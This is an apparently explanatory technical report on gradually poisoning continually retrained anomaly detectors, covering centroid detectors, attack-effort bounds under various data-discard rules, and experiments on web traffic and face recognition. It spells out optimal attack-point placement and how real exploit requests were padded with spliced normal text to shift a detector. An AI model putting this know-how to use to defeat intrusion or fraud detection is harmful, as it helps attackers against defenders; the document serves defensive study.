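# Defending continually retrained anomaly detectors against gradual poisoning: discarding old data, sliding windows and filtering suspicious points

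## How can an attacker steer a detector that keeps learning?

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs too much from them. Organisations run these detectors on network traffic, card payments, patient monitors and industrial sensors, mostly because the events they fear are rare or have never happened before. A conventional virus scanner compares incoming data with a catalogue of known attacks, so it misses the first copy of a new worm. An anomaly detector needs no example of the worm, only a good description of ordinary traffic and a threshold beyond which traffic counts as abnormal.

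Some detectors keep retraining on the data they observe after they are installed. Retraining keeps their description of "normal" up to date, but it also lets anyone who can send them data influence that description. In gradual poisoning, an attacker adds training points that each pass as normal but together move the detector's boundary until something harmful falls inside it. Researchers also call this a boiling-frog or frog-boiling attack, after the frog that supposedly stays in the pot if the water warms slowly enough.

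Wang and Stolfo's *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* describes PAYL, an anomaly detector that counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in the contents of packets going to a given service. It stores the average and standard deviation of each value's frequency. PAYL scores a new packet by its distance from those averages, dividing the difference for each byte value by (roughly) that value's standard deviation. If the score exceeds a threshold, PAYL raises an alert.

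### Why detectors retrain

Change over time in what normal data look like, whatever its cause, is called drift. Kloft and Laskov (2012) point out in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that network traffic varies with the time of day, and that the system calls a computer makes depend on which applications it is running. A detector trained on last year's traffic will raise false alarms about this year's, and it may also accept things that have since become unusual. Wang and Stolfo therefore made incremental updating one of PAYL's design goals, and proposed a decay parameter that gradually reduces the influence of old examples on the averages.

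Commercial products also train on recent data. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, CloudWatch, a monitoring service for cloud systems, trains on up to two weeks of past measurements and retrains when the values evolve or change suddenly. Operators can exclude chosen periods from training, such as the time of a software deployment. Microsoft gives a typical training period of 7 to 21 days for the customisable anomaly rules in Sentinel, its security-monitoring product.

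It is not settled whether continual updating improves detection. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors that train once on an initial batch with detectors that keep updating, using 17 collections of real time series. The detectors that trained once usually did better. On series with clear drift, the gap narrowed but did not reverse. Gradual poisoning cannot alter a detector that has stopped learning, so a frozen detector is probably the better choice for an operator whose needs it meets. However, the benchmark consists largely of sensor, medical and facility recordings, and it does not show how long a frozen detector would stay usable on data such as the traffic of a growing company.

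When operators retrain a detector, they rarely check the new data by hand before using it. There is too much of it, and a detector that needed a human verdict on every training point would lose most of its purpose. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) notes that a learner that changes over time gives an adversary the opportunity to shape the change, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect. The damage can also persist in continually trained systems that keep a replay buffer, a store of past examples reused at each update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a single corruption of that store carries forward into every later update.

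*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a doctoral dissertation, grew out of work on a filter for email viruses that Nelson had helped to build. The filter's designers had tried to anticipate how viruses might change, but had never considered that malicious messages might get into the training data. That oversight led to Nelson's theoretical work on poisoning.

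### The centroid detector

Real detectors are awkward to analyse, so much of the mathematics of gradual poisoning concerns one that is simple enough for exact answers. A centroid detector accepts a point if it lies within a fixed radius of the mean of the training data. Each observation is a list of numbers, and so a point *x* in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers in the list. Given *n* training points *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the centre is their mean:

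*c* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

The detector accepts *x* as normal if its straight-line distance from *c* is at most *r* (‖*x* − *c*‖ ≤ *r*), and flags it otherwise. The accepted region is a disc in two dimensions and a ball in more, so much of the literature calls this a hypersphere detector.

Barreno and colleagues chose this detector in 2006 because it allows an exact analysis; they did not present it as the state of the art. It is more realistic than it looks, since PAYL is closely related and differs in how it weights distance. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) add that the method can be extended with a kernel function, which implicitly maps the data into a space with more dimensions. A ball in that space can correspond to an irregular region in the original space, even one in several pieces.

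The radius *r* stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov give two practical reasons for this. Operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at false alarms, and a radius that adjusted itself would give the attacker a second thing to poison. The centre moves with the data, subject to the self-admission rule, under which the detector retrains only on points that its current version classified as normal and discards everything it flags. Nelson calls this policy "bootstrapping". Detectors that don't use centroids can use it too. In *MemStream* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2021), a neural network compresses each record, and the record replaces the oldest entry in the detector's memory only if its anomaly score is below a threshold.

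The self-admission rule stops the crudest attack, which is to send the same malicious packet repeatedly until the detector accepts it. The detector rejects every copy and learns from none of them. But a point just inside the boundary counts as much in the new mean as a point at the centre, and earlier accepted points determine the centre used in the test. The rule also cannot distinguish a sudden legitimate change from an attack. If normal data jump by much more than the radius, the detector rejects all the new data and never catches up.

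### What the attacker can do

Kloft and Laskov compare the attacker's access to file permissions. The attacker has "append" permission but not "write" permission, so they can send new points but cannot alter or delete stored ones. Anyone who can send requests to a public web server has this kind of access. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the detector started from clean data, so any corruption of its centre must happen later.

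The attacker wants the detector to eventually accept one particular abnormal point, the target *A*, as normal. *A* might be the packet that carries a working exploit. At first it lies outside the boundary, so the detector would flag it. In Barreno and colleagues' terms, this is a causative attack because it works through the training data, a targeted attack because it concerns a single point, and an integrity attack because it aims to get something harmful accepted. A different kind of attack tries to cause so many errors that the operator switches the detector off.

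The sources disagree about how easily an attacker can learn what the detector treats as normal. Wang and Stolfo thought PAYL resistant to imitation of normal traffic because an outsider would have to eavesdrop for a long time to find out what normal traffic at the victim's site looks like. Kloft and Laskov consider the learned model relatively easy to obtain, since eavesdropping on the same application yields roughly the data on which the detector trained. They assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and, throughout the attack, the exact position of the centre. They justify the assumption about the algorithm by Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the mechanism secret. Whoever is right about eavesdropping, Kloft and Laskov's assumption is better for working out guarantees, because a limit on what a fully informed attacker can do also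 holds for one who knows less.

Barreno and colleagues go further and let the attacker supply every point that arrives once the attack has begun. Nelson concedes that this is unrealistic. A working system also receives honest data, meaning points that do not come from the attacker, so the attacker's share of all incoming points, written ν, becomes a separate variable.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the adversary inserts or modifies training samples, from evasion, in which the adversary modifies the samples that a finished model has to classify. An evader would disguise the exploit packet, perhaps by padding it with ordinary-looking bytes, until it fell inside the existing boundary. A poisoner would leave the packet unchanged and corrupt the training data until the boundary moved to include it. Evasion has had more attention, at least in industrial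 control, where *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) finds much less direct study of training-time corruption.

### The best single step

Suppose the attacker may add one point. Where should it go?

Suppose a detector in two dimensions has its centre at (0, 0) and radius 1, was trained on 99 points, and the attacker's target is at (3, 0). The centre is the mean of the training points, so one more accepted point *x* moves it a hundredth of the way towards *x*. If the attacker sends the target itself, the detector rejects it and the centre doesn't move. A point at (0.5, 0) is accepted and moves the centre to (0.005, 0). A point at (0.6, 0.8), exactly on the boundary, moves the centre to (0.006, 0.008). This is twice as far, but mostly sideways, so the centre ends up hardly any closer to the target than it did with (0.5, 0). The accepted point that brings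 the centre closest to the target is (1, 0), where the line from the centre to the target crosses the boundary, and it moves the centre to (0.01, 0).

The general argument is short. Write *w* for the weight of the new point. The new centre is

*c* + *w*(*x* − *c*)

and since an accepted *x* is at most *r* away from *c*, the new centre is at most *wr* away from the old one. The positions that the attacker can reach in one step therefore fill a small disc of radius *wr* around the old centre. Of all the positions in that disc, the one closest to the target is on its edge, on the straight line towards the target. To get there the attacker must send

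*x* = *c* + *r**a*

where *a* is the direction from the centre to the target, as a vector of length one. Kloft and Laskov prove the same thing algebraically, and the proof does not depend on the number of dimensions.

The attack is gradual because each accepted point lets the attacker place the next one slightly farther out. In the example, the centre is now at (0.01, 0), so the boundary crosses the line at (1.01, 0), which is the best place for the second point. The original detector would have rejected that point, but the current one accepts it because the first point moved the boundary.

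The argument depends on two assumptions that do not always hold. The first is that the choice of *x* does not affect which old point, if any, the detector drops to make room. Under some removal rules it does, and the best point can then lie elsewhere. The second is that the attacker can place a point anywhere in the space. Real packets cannot produce every position, and with a kernel function there may be no actual input that corresponds to the ideal point, in which case the attacker must use one that maps close to it.

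### Relative displacement

Distances in raw units mean little, since they depend on how the features happen to be scaled. The literature measures progress in radii instead. Let *c*₀ be the centre before the attack, *cᵢ* the centre after *i* steps, and *a* the direction from *c*₀ to the target. The relative displacement is

*Dᵢ* = (*cᵢ* − *c*₀) · *a* / *r*

The dot product measures only movement towards the target. If *r* = 1 and the target lies along the first axis, a centre that has moved from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.2) has a relative displacement of 0.5.

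Nelson places the target *D* radii outside the boundary, which is *D* + 1 radii from the original centre. The detector accepts the target once the centre is within one radius of it, so the attacker must move the centre *D* radii. In the example above, the target was 3 radii from the centre and 2 outside the boundary, so *D* = 2. This distance is exact if the centre moves straight towards the target. If other data have also pushed the centre sideways, the attacker must move it slightly further.

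Because *r* is in the denominator, a smaller radius makes the attack harder. The same target is more radii away, and each accepted point moves the centre a shorter distance. Barreno and colleagues mention this as an advantage of a small radius. However, a smaller radius also rejects more honest data, which limits how far the defender can shrink it.

### Three kinds of defence, and how to compare them

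The simplest policy is the never-discard rule, under which every accepted point stays in the training set. The effort an attacker needs then grows exponentially with how far they want to shift the detector, but the detector also adapts to drift more and more slowly. The proposed defences are all meant to keep a detector adaptable without making it easy to steer.

Exponential forgetting gives each new point weight 1/*n* and shrinks the weight of all earlier data in proportion. A sliding window keeps only the *n* most recent accepted points, dropping the oldest whenever it adds a new one. Sanitisation removes suspicious points before the detector retrains, using some test beyond the self-admission rule. Forgetting reduces the influence of old poisoned points, but also of the honest points that were holding the centre in place.

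Defences can be compared on three measures. The first is the number of points the attacker needs to move the boundary a given distance, which Nelson calls the attacker's effort. Its significance depends on the system. Ten thousand points may be a few minutes of requests to a busy web server, but they are more than a year of readings from a sensor that reports once an hour. The second is the furthest the attacker can push the boundary with unlimited time. If that limit falls short of the target, the attack fails however many points the attacker sends. If there is no limit, the defence only delays the attack. The third is the recovery time, meaning how long the boundary takes to return to roughly its old position once the attacker stops. A detector that moves slowly under attack may also recover slowly, and the target stays inside the boundary until it does.

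## How hard is the attack if no data are ever discarded?

Under the never-discard rule, also called an infinite horizon, every accepted point permanently counts equally in the mean. The operator can calculate the next centre from a running mean and a count, without storing all the points. This was the first policy for which researchers calculated resistance to poisoning. According to Joseph and colleagues, the mathematics dates back to Nelson's work in 2005 and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph. Barreno and colleagues also published a version in 2006.

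All of this early work assumes the attacker supplies every new point. Honest data arriving at the same time would, on average, pull the centre back, so the numbers below are for the attacker's best case.

### From one step to many

Suppose the detector starts with *n* training points, and the attacker puts each new point in the best place, one radius from the centre towards the target. The first attack point brings the total to *n* + 1 and has a weight of 1/(*n* + 1), so it moves the centre by 1/(*n* + 1) radii. The second moves it by 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* attack points the relative displacement is

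*Dᵢ* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)

The size of each step depends only on how many points the detector has already accepted, not on where the centre is. The attacker's best plan for the whole attack is therefore to take the best step every time, as Kloft and Laskov note.

The sum has a simple upper bound. Picture the curve 1/*x*, and draw each term 1/(*n* + *k*) as a rectangle of width 1 between *n* + *k* − 1 and *n* + *k*. Because the curve falls from left to right, it comes down to the rectangle's height only at the right-hand edge, so the rectangle fits underneath. All *i* rectangles together fit under the curve between *n* and *n* + *i*, where the area is ln(*n* + *i*) − ln(*n*). Hence

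*Dᵢ* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

Kloft and Laskov derive the same bound from a known property of the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Solving for *i* gives the number of points that the attacker needs for a displacement of *D*:

*i* ≥ *n*(*e*^*D* − 1)

The detector in the earlier example has 99 training points and a radius of 1, and the attacker's target lies 2 radii outside the boundary. By the formula, the attacker needs at least 633 points. Adding up the shifts one by one gives 636, so the bound is very close to the true number. The first attack point moves the centre by 1/100 of a radius, and the last moves it by 1/735.

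To move the centre by one more radius, the attacker must multiply the total number of points in the training set by *e*, or about 2.7. In the example, the attacker needs about 170 points for the first radius, another 462 for the second and another 1,257 for the third. An attacker who doubles the original training set moves the centre by less than 0.7 radii.

The growth is so steep because the attacker's earlier points end up pulling the centre back. The first attack point lies at (1, 0), a full radius ahead of the original centre, and pulls the centre forward. By the time the centre has reached (2, 0), that point is a full radius behind it and pulls it back. Roughly the first 170 attack points now lie behind the centre along with the honest data, so the attacker has to outweigh their own earlier points as well to move the centre further.

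However, the harmonic series grows without limit, so a patient attacker can reach any target, no matter how far away. With 99 initial points, moving the centre 10 radii takes about 2.2 million attack points. That is a lot for some systems, but others receive that many points in an afternoon.

Recovery is also slow. If the attacker stops and honest data centred on the old position start to arrive, the displacement halves only when there are as many new points as earlier ones, including the attack points. This assumes that the detector accepts the honest points. If normal data lie within one radius of (0, 0), a detector centred at (2, 0) rejects practically all of them and never recovers without help.

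### When the detector retrains only occasionally

The calculation so far assumes that the detector retrains after every point. But many detectors retrain on a schedule, perhaps nightly or weekly, so the boundary stays the same for all points that arrive between two retrainings. Let *T* be the number of retraining rounds the attacker can wait for. Barreno and colleagues worked out the attacker's best plan for a detector with no initial data.

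Write *M*ₜ for the total number of points after round *t*. In that round the attacker adds *M*ₜ − *M*ₜ₋₁ points, all one radius ahead of the centre. They make up a fraction 1 − *M*ₜ₋₁/*M*ₜ of the new training set, so the centre moves by that many radii. In the first round it moves a full radius, because there are no earlier data to hold it back. Over all the rounds,

*D* = *T* − (*M*₁/*M*₂ + *M*₂/*M*₃ + … + *M*_(*T*−1)/*M*_*T*)

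The attacker wants the sum in brackets to be as small as possible. If the *T* − 1 fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except *M*₁/*M*_*T*. That product is fixed if the attacker sends one point in the first round and has a total budget of *M*. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so the training set should grow by the same factor in every round. Substituting this into the equation and solving for *M* gives

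*M* ≥ ((*T* − 1)/(*T* − *D*))^(*T*−1)

For a displacement of 3 radii in four rounds, this comes to 3³ = 27 points. The attacker sends 1, 2, 6 and 18 points, so the training set triples in each round after the first. The first round moves the centre one radius, and each later round moves it two thirds of a radius.

Sending all 27 points in the first round would be a poor strategy, because they would all land on the same spot and move the centre only one radius, as far as a single point would. They would then anchor the centre there. Dividing the budget evenly, with seven points in each of the first three rounds and six in the last, is better but still moves the centre only about 2.06 radii.

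The attack needs fewer points when it is spread over more rounds. With ten rounds, the bound for moving the centre 3 radii falls to about 9.6 points, and as the number of rounds grows it approaches *e*^(*D*−1), or about 7.4. Both figures allow fractions of a point. An attacker restricted to whole points needs 11, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11 is the first such sum to exceed 3. Fewer rounds increase the number of points needed, and with too few the attack is impossible. Three rounds are never enough for 3 radii, because no round can move the centre more than one radius and only the first can move it that far here.

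This version of the formula is useless for targets within one radius of the boundary, as Barreno and colleagues acknowledge. Without initial data, the first attack point alone moves the centre far enough. Nelson puts the *n* initial points back and obtains

*i* ≥ *n*((1 − *D*/*T*)^(−*T*) − 1)

which approaches the earlier bound, *n*(*e*^*D* − 1), as *T* grows. For the detector with 99 initial points and a target 2 radii outside the boundary, the minimum costs are:

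| Retraining rounds | Attack points needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2,574 |
| 4 | 1,485 |
| 10 | 824 |
| 52 | 662 |
| No limit | 633 |

Retraining less often therefore helps the operator only if the number of rounds is close to the number of radii the attacker has to cover. A detector that retrains weekly gives an attacker 52 rounds in a year, and attacking it then takes less than 5% more effort than attacking one that retrains after every point. The attacker must wait at least three weeks, however, which gives the operator some time.

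Nelson found the best allocation by showing that the problem is equivalent to stacking blocks so that the pile leans as far as possible over an edge without toppling. If each block is two radii long, the top one can stick out by one radius, the next by half a radius and the one after that by a third, so the overhangs again form the harmonic series. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a later textbook by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, uses the same analogy, with blocks of varying mass for an attacker with a deadline. It then extends the analysis to detectors that replace old data and to attackers who control only part of the incoming data.

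### Targets close to the boundary

The exponential growth in the number of points an attacker needs matters only for distant targets. When *D* is small, *e*^*D* − 1 is almost the same as *D*, so the attacker needs about *nD* points. The exponential adds about 5% to that figure at a tenth of a radius and 72% at one radius, and it begins to dominate only at greater distances.

Real attacks can lie very close to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests at a research institute over ten days and trained centroid detectors on samples of 1,000. They set the radius so that the detector would flag one normal request in a thousand. They then measured how far outside the boundary 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security, fell. The nearest was 0.058 radii outside and the farthest 0.179.

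For a detector with 1,000 initial points, an attacker would need about 60 and 196 points to reach those exploits, according to the bound. If the number of points were proportional to distance, it would be 58 and 179. At the site's average rate of traffic, 196 requests arrive in about 20 minutes. Kloft and Laskov observe that the never-discard bound is almost a straight line over the range their attacks needed.

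These distances partly reflect how Kloft and Laskov represented the data. They represented each request as a vector of the three-byte sequences it contained and scaled every vector to the same length, which probably keeps any request from lying very far from the centre. A detector with other features might put the same exploits several radii away, and the exponential growth in attack effort would then matter. But an operator can't assume that an exploit nobody has seen yet will lie that far out, and an attacker with several exploits will prefer one that is already close to the centre.

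For nearby targets, most of the protection comes from *n*, the amount of data accumulated before the attack, so the rule is weakest when the detector is new. If the detector on that site had accepted a year of honest requests, about 5.3 million, reaching the farthest of the 20 exploits would take roughly a million attack points. Even an attacker who replaced all the site's traffic would need ten weeks to send that many at the site's normal rate.

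### The cost in adaptability

A new point has less weight as the training set grows, whether it is malicious or legitimate, so the growth that makes the detector harder to poison also makes it slower to follow legitimate drift.

Suppose normal data suddenly shift by half a radius and the detector keeps accepting them. If it had *n* points before the shift, then after *m* new points its centre has covered a fraction *m*/(*n* + *m*) of the distance. Covering nine tenths of the distance takes 9*n* new points, so a detector with a year of data would need nine years at a constant rate of traffic. In practice it would take longer, because the self-admission rule rejects any normal points that now fall outside the boundary.

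If normal data drift in one direction at a constant speed, the mean of everything seen so far is always halfway along the path, so the centre keeps falling farther behind. Once the data have moved two radii from where they began, a typical new point lies on the boundary. After that, the detector rejects most normal data and has little chance of catching up.

In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) call Nelson and Joseph's result "surprisingly optimistic" but consider its assumption of unlimited memory unrealistic. In their longer 2012 paper, they argue that remembering every point essentially defeats the purpose of a detector that learns online. Nelson had already conceded that the accumulating data make such a detector considerably less useful.

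This objection is hard to answer. An operator who can tolerate a detector that takes years to adjust could probably stop retraining it instead, but one who needs it to keep up with change has to give old data less influence somehow.

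## Does discarding old data slow the attacker down?

Discarding old data makes the attack faster, at least when the attacker supplies all the new data. If the detector drops a point whenever it adds one, its training set stays at *n* points instead of growing, so the thousandth attack point has as much weight as the first.

Discarding data speeds up the attack by an amount that depends on which point the detector drops. Kloft and Laskov examine four rules for choosing that point and conclude that an attacker who fully controls the data can defeat a centroid detector under any of them.

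### Four rules for dropping a point

When a detector with *n* points adds *x* and drops *x*_old, its centre moves from *c* to

*c* + (*x* − *x*_old)/*n*

The attacker's progress depends on the gap between the new point and the one it replaces. Suppose a detector has 100 points, a radius of 1 and its centre at (0, 0), and the attacker sends (1, 0) to pull the centre towards a target in that direction. The centre moves 0.006 if the detector drops a point at (0.4, 0), and 0.015 if it drops one at (−0.5, 0). The attacker gains most when the dropped point is far from the centre, on the side opposite the target.

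The four rules are:

- Oldest-out drops the point that has been in the training set longest. This is the ordinary sliding window.
- Random-out drops a point at random.
- Nearest-out drops the stored point closest to the new one.
- Average-out subtracts the current mean instead of any actual point.

Average-out needs only the centre in memory. The other three rules require the detector to store all *n* points.

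Designers have good reason to prefer oldest-out when nobody is attacking. Bhatia and colleagues tested several replacement rules in MemStream on a standard set of network-connection records whose normal behaviour drifts. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal record. MemStream reached 0.980 with oldest-out, 0.946 with both random replacement and a rule that drops the least recently used record, and 0.938 when its memory never changed. They argue that oldest-out did best because it alone keeps an unbroken stretch of recent data, and so a true picture of the current trend.

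### Average-out moves at a constant speed

Average-out is the easiest rule to analyse. Putting *c* in place of *x*_old gives a new centre of

*c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n* = (1 − 1/*n*)*c* + *x*/*n*

This is exponential forgetting. After *n* further points, an old point retains about 37% of its original weight, and after 3*n* about 5%.

The attacker's best point is still one radius ahead of the centre, so *x* − *c* is always one radius long in the direction of the target. Each attack point moves the centre 1/*n* of a radius, and after *i* of them

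*Dᵢ* = *i*/*n*

The steps do not shrink as they do under the never-discard rule, so the attacker needs only *nD* points to move the centre *D* radii. In the earlier example with *n* = 99 training points, moving the centre 2 radii took 636 attack points under the never-discard rule, but takes 198 with average-out. Moving it 10 radii takes 990 points instead of about 2.2 million.

Kloft and Laskov call this result "surprisingly pessimistic", given how little the update rule has changed. Much of the difference arises because exponential forgetting gradually removes the attacker's old points, which would otherwise pull the centre back.

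Random-out gives the same speed on average. The expected position of a randomly chosen point is the mean of the training set, so the expected gap between the new point and the one it replaces is again one radius. Kloft and Laskov state in a separate theorem in their 2010 preprint that the expected displacement after *i* attack points is *i*/*n*. A particular attack may be somewhat faster or slower, depending on which points the detector drops.

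*Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) provides an independent test of average-out against never-discard in face recognition. The system it studies stores the average of *n* = 10 images of each user. It accepts a new image that is close enough to this average, and updates the average with images that are closer still, so that it can follow changes such as ageing. The attacker shows the camera printed faces, each slightly more like their own, until the stored face is the attacker's. The experiment used 60 webcam images of each of 40 people and tried all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim. It assumed that the attacker knew the system completely and that no genuine images arrived during the attack.

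With average-out, most attacks had completely replaced the victim's face after 10 to 20 images. By the formula, the centre had then moved one to two radii, where the radius is the distance within which the system learns from an image. The never-discard bound for the same distances is 17 to 64 images, and Biggio and colleagues found that the attack did take far longer under that rule. Halving *n* to 5 halved the number of images needed under both rules.

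An attacker can get in before the replacement is complete. Before the attack, the system accepted a stranger as the victim about 1% of the time. After five images under average-out, it accepted the attacker's real face 10 to 20% of the time and still recognised the victim about as often as before. After ten images, the attacker's rate was close to 50% for most victims, but by then many victims had trouble getting in themselves. Under the never-discard rule, the attacker's chances also rose noticeably within a few images, though by less.

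The threshold for updating was so strict that, when nobody was attacking, the system made no updates for most users. It had lost most of its ability to adapt to genuine faces but was still easy to poison, because the attacker could design each image to fall just within the threshold.

Later work did not assume that the attacker had complete knowledge. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) attacked face recognition based on deep neural networks. Their attacker had a photograph of the victim but did not know the stored template. The attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten images when the attacker knew the network, and in about 15% otherwise.

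### The sliding window is faster still

Kloft and Laskov say that the analysis of oldest-out is similar to that of average-out, because the attacker knows in advance which point will leave. In their preprint, they add that the pessimistic result therefore still holds. They do not work out the attacker's speed, so the calculation below is not theirs, but it uses only their update rule. It shows that the attacker's speed differs by a factor of about two between the two rules.

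Start with a window of *n* honest points whose mean is the original centre. For the first *n* steps, every point that leaves is honest. Some of these points lie ahead of the original centre and some behind it, but on average they lie at a displacement of zero. The attacker's new point lies one radius ahead of the current centre, at *Dᵢ* + 1. The average gap is therefore *Dᵢ* + 1 radii, and

*Dᵢ*₊₁ = *Dᵢ* + (*Dᵢ* + 1)/*n*

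Each step multiplies *D* + 1 by 1 + 1/*n*. Since *D* starts at zero,

*Dᵢ* = (1 + 1/*n*)^*i* − 1 ≈ *e*^(*i*/*n*) − 1

The centre's displacement now grows exponentially, which helps the attacker. The farther the centre has moved, the farther behind it the remaining honest points lie, and the more the attacker gains when one of them is discarded. After *n* attack points the centre has moved about 1.72 radii, compared with 1 radius under average-out and 0.69 under the never-discard rule.

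This acceleration ends when the last honest point is gone. From then on, each new attack point replaces the one the attacker sent *n* steps earlier, when the centre was at *Dᵢ*₋ₙ. Both points were one radius ahead of the centre when they arrived, so the gap between them is *Dᵢ* − *Dᵢ*₋ₙ, the distance the centre has moved over the last *n* points. The speed drops from about 2.72 radii per *n* points to 1.72, rises again, and settles at 2.

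The factor of 2 comes from how the attack points are spread across the window. Once the attack is moving steadily, the window contains *n* attack points spaced evenly along a line, with the centre in the middle. The newest point lies one radius ahead of the centre, so the oldest lies about one radius behind it. Replacing the oldest with a new one moves one point forward by two radii, which moves the centre by 2/*n* radii. After the first window, the displacement stays close to 2*i*/*n* − 1/3.

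The attacker cannot do better by placing early points less far forward than the detector allows. The centre is the mean of the last *n* points, and each new point can lie at most one radius ahead of the current centre. Placing a point farther forward can therefore only raise the limit for later points.

For a detector with *n* = 1,000, the attacker needs roughly these numbers of points:

| Distance to move the centre | Never-discard | Average-out | Sliding window |
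|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 radii | 221 | 200 | 182 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 | 1,670 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

At a distance of 5 radii, the attacker needs 55 times as many points against the never-discard rule as against the sliding window. At 0.2 radii, the sliding window reduces the number needed by only 18%, and all 20 exploits that Kloft and Laskov measured were closer than that. If both rules start from training sets of equal size, an operator facing such exploits gives up little protection by discarding old data.

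In practice, a detector that never discards data keeps accumulating honest points until the attack begins, while a sliding window stays at 1,000 points. After a year of traffic at the site in Kloft and Laskov's study, an attacker would need about a million attack points to reach the farthest exploit if the detector never discarded data, but still only about 165 if it used the 1,000-point window.

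### Why nearest-out fails too

Nearest-out looks like a promising remedy because an attack that always pushes in the same direction uses points that lie close together, so new attack points replace earlier ones instead of honest data.

Suppose the attacker uses the usual strategy against a detector with 100 points, placing each new point one radius ahead of the centre. The first attack point replaces the nearest honest point and moves the centre slightly. The second lands so close to the first that the detector drops the first, and the centre moves only a hundredth of the distance between them. The third moves the centre a hundredth as far as the second did. The attack stalls almost immediately, with all but one of the honest points still in the detector.

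But an attacker who knows the stored points can choose which of them to push out. Each stored point has a Voronoi cell, the region closer to that point than to any other stored point. A new point pushes out the stored point whose cell it lands in. For each cell, the attacker can find the position inside the detector's boundary that lies farthest ahead of the stored point, then use the cell with the largest gain. The best position is usually at a corner of the cell or where the cell meets the boundary. Standard optimisation software can find it quickly, although the attacker must check up to *n* cells for every point they send.

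As the accepted region moves, some cells may end up entirely outside it. The detector will reject any new point that lands in such a cell, so the cell's existing training point can no longer be replaced. This "immune" point stays in the training set permanently and holds the centre back. The attacker therefore has to first replace the points whose cells are about to leave the region, even if replacing another point would move the centre further at that moment.

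Kloft and Laskov could not derive a formula for this attack's progress, which depends on the complicated geometry of the cells, so they simulated it. They drew 100 starting points from a Gaussian distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions and set the radius so that the detector rejected one normal point in a thousand. They then sent 500 attack points towards a random target and averaged the results over ten runs. Apart from the precaution against immune points, their attack took the best single step available each time, so planning several steps ahead might work better.

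The centre moved at a constant speed in every case. The speed rose with the number of dimensions and levelled off once there were more dimensions than training points. In low dimensions, the total displacement was similar to that of a never-discard detector, which an attacker can move at most 1.79 radii with 500 points. A longer attack would move nearest-out further than never-discard, because progress against never-discard keeps slowing down. In high dimensions, nearest-out did worse than average-out, which the attacker can move 5 radii with 500 points.

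Kloft and Laskov explain the effect of dimension with a rough argument about volume. Imagine that the cells are *n* small balls of radius *ρ* that together fill the accepted ball of radius *r*. In *d* dimensions a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power *d*, so *nρ*^*d* ≈ *r*^*d* and

*ρ* ≈ *r*/*n*^(1/*d*)

An attacker who places a point at the edge of a small ball moves one of the *n* training points forward by *ρ*, and the centre by *ρ*/*n*. With 100 points in 2 dimensions, *ρ* is a tenth of *r*, so the attack should run at a tenth of the average-out speed. The fraction rises to 56% in 8 dimensions and 95% in 100. In high dimensions even the nearest stored point is far away, so dropping it instead of some other point protects the detector very little. This argument does not explain why nearest-out did even worse than average-out, because it is based on each replacement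 moving a training point forward by at most one radius. Replacing a point behind the centre with one near the front boundary can produce a larger move.

Real data often have many dimensions. Kloft and Laskov represented web requests by their three-byte sequences, which gives about 16.8 million dimensions. Most of these hardly matter, but capturing 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests still took 250 directions. Kloft and Laskov concluded that nearest-out would offer little protection on such data.

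They tested this on the recorded web traffic. Each detector started with 250 normal requests and a radius that gave a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. The attacker then tried to get one of the 20 exploits accepted, again supplying all the new data.

The attacker could not place points freely, because a web request is a string of bytes and most positions in the space correspond to no string. Finding the string closest to a given position is computationally intractable in general. But Kloft and Laskov proved that the best attack point is always a combination of the stored points and the attack direction, so they could approximate that point by joining normal requests together in suitable proportions. The joined text can go in a part of the request that the server ignores, such as the body of a request type that does not need one. The resulting requests may be noticeably long.

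The detector accepted the exploits after the attacker had replaced between 2 and 35% of its training set, or roughly 5 to 87 requests. At the site's average rate of about ten requests a minute, 87 requests take less than nine minutes. The centre moved about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, which Kloft and Laskov attribute to the approximations needed to build real requests. Nearest-out may therefore have made the attacker do twice as much work as average-out would, but it requires storing and searching all the points. Kloft and Laskov did not repeat this test with the other rules, which they considered trivial to attack.

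### How large should the window be?

Kloft and Laskov suggest a large *n* as a compromise. The number of attack points needed for a given distance is proportional to *n* under average-out and practically proportional to it with a sliding window. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports a similar dependence for a neural detector. The number of poisoning points depended strongly on the size of the training set and grew almost linearly with the size of the attack.

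But a larger *n* also slows legitimate adaptation in the same proportion. If normal data suddenly shift, but not so far that the detector rejects them, a sliding window covers 90% of the shift after 0.9*n* new points, and average-out does so after 2.3*n*.

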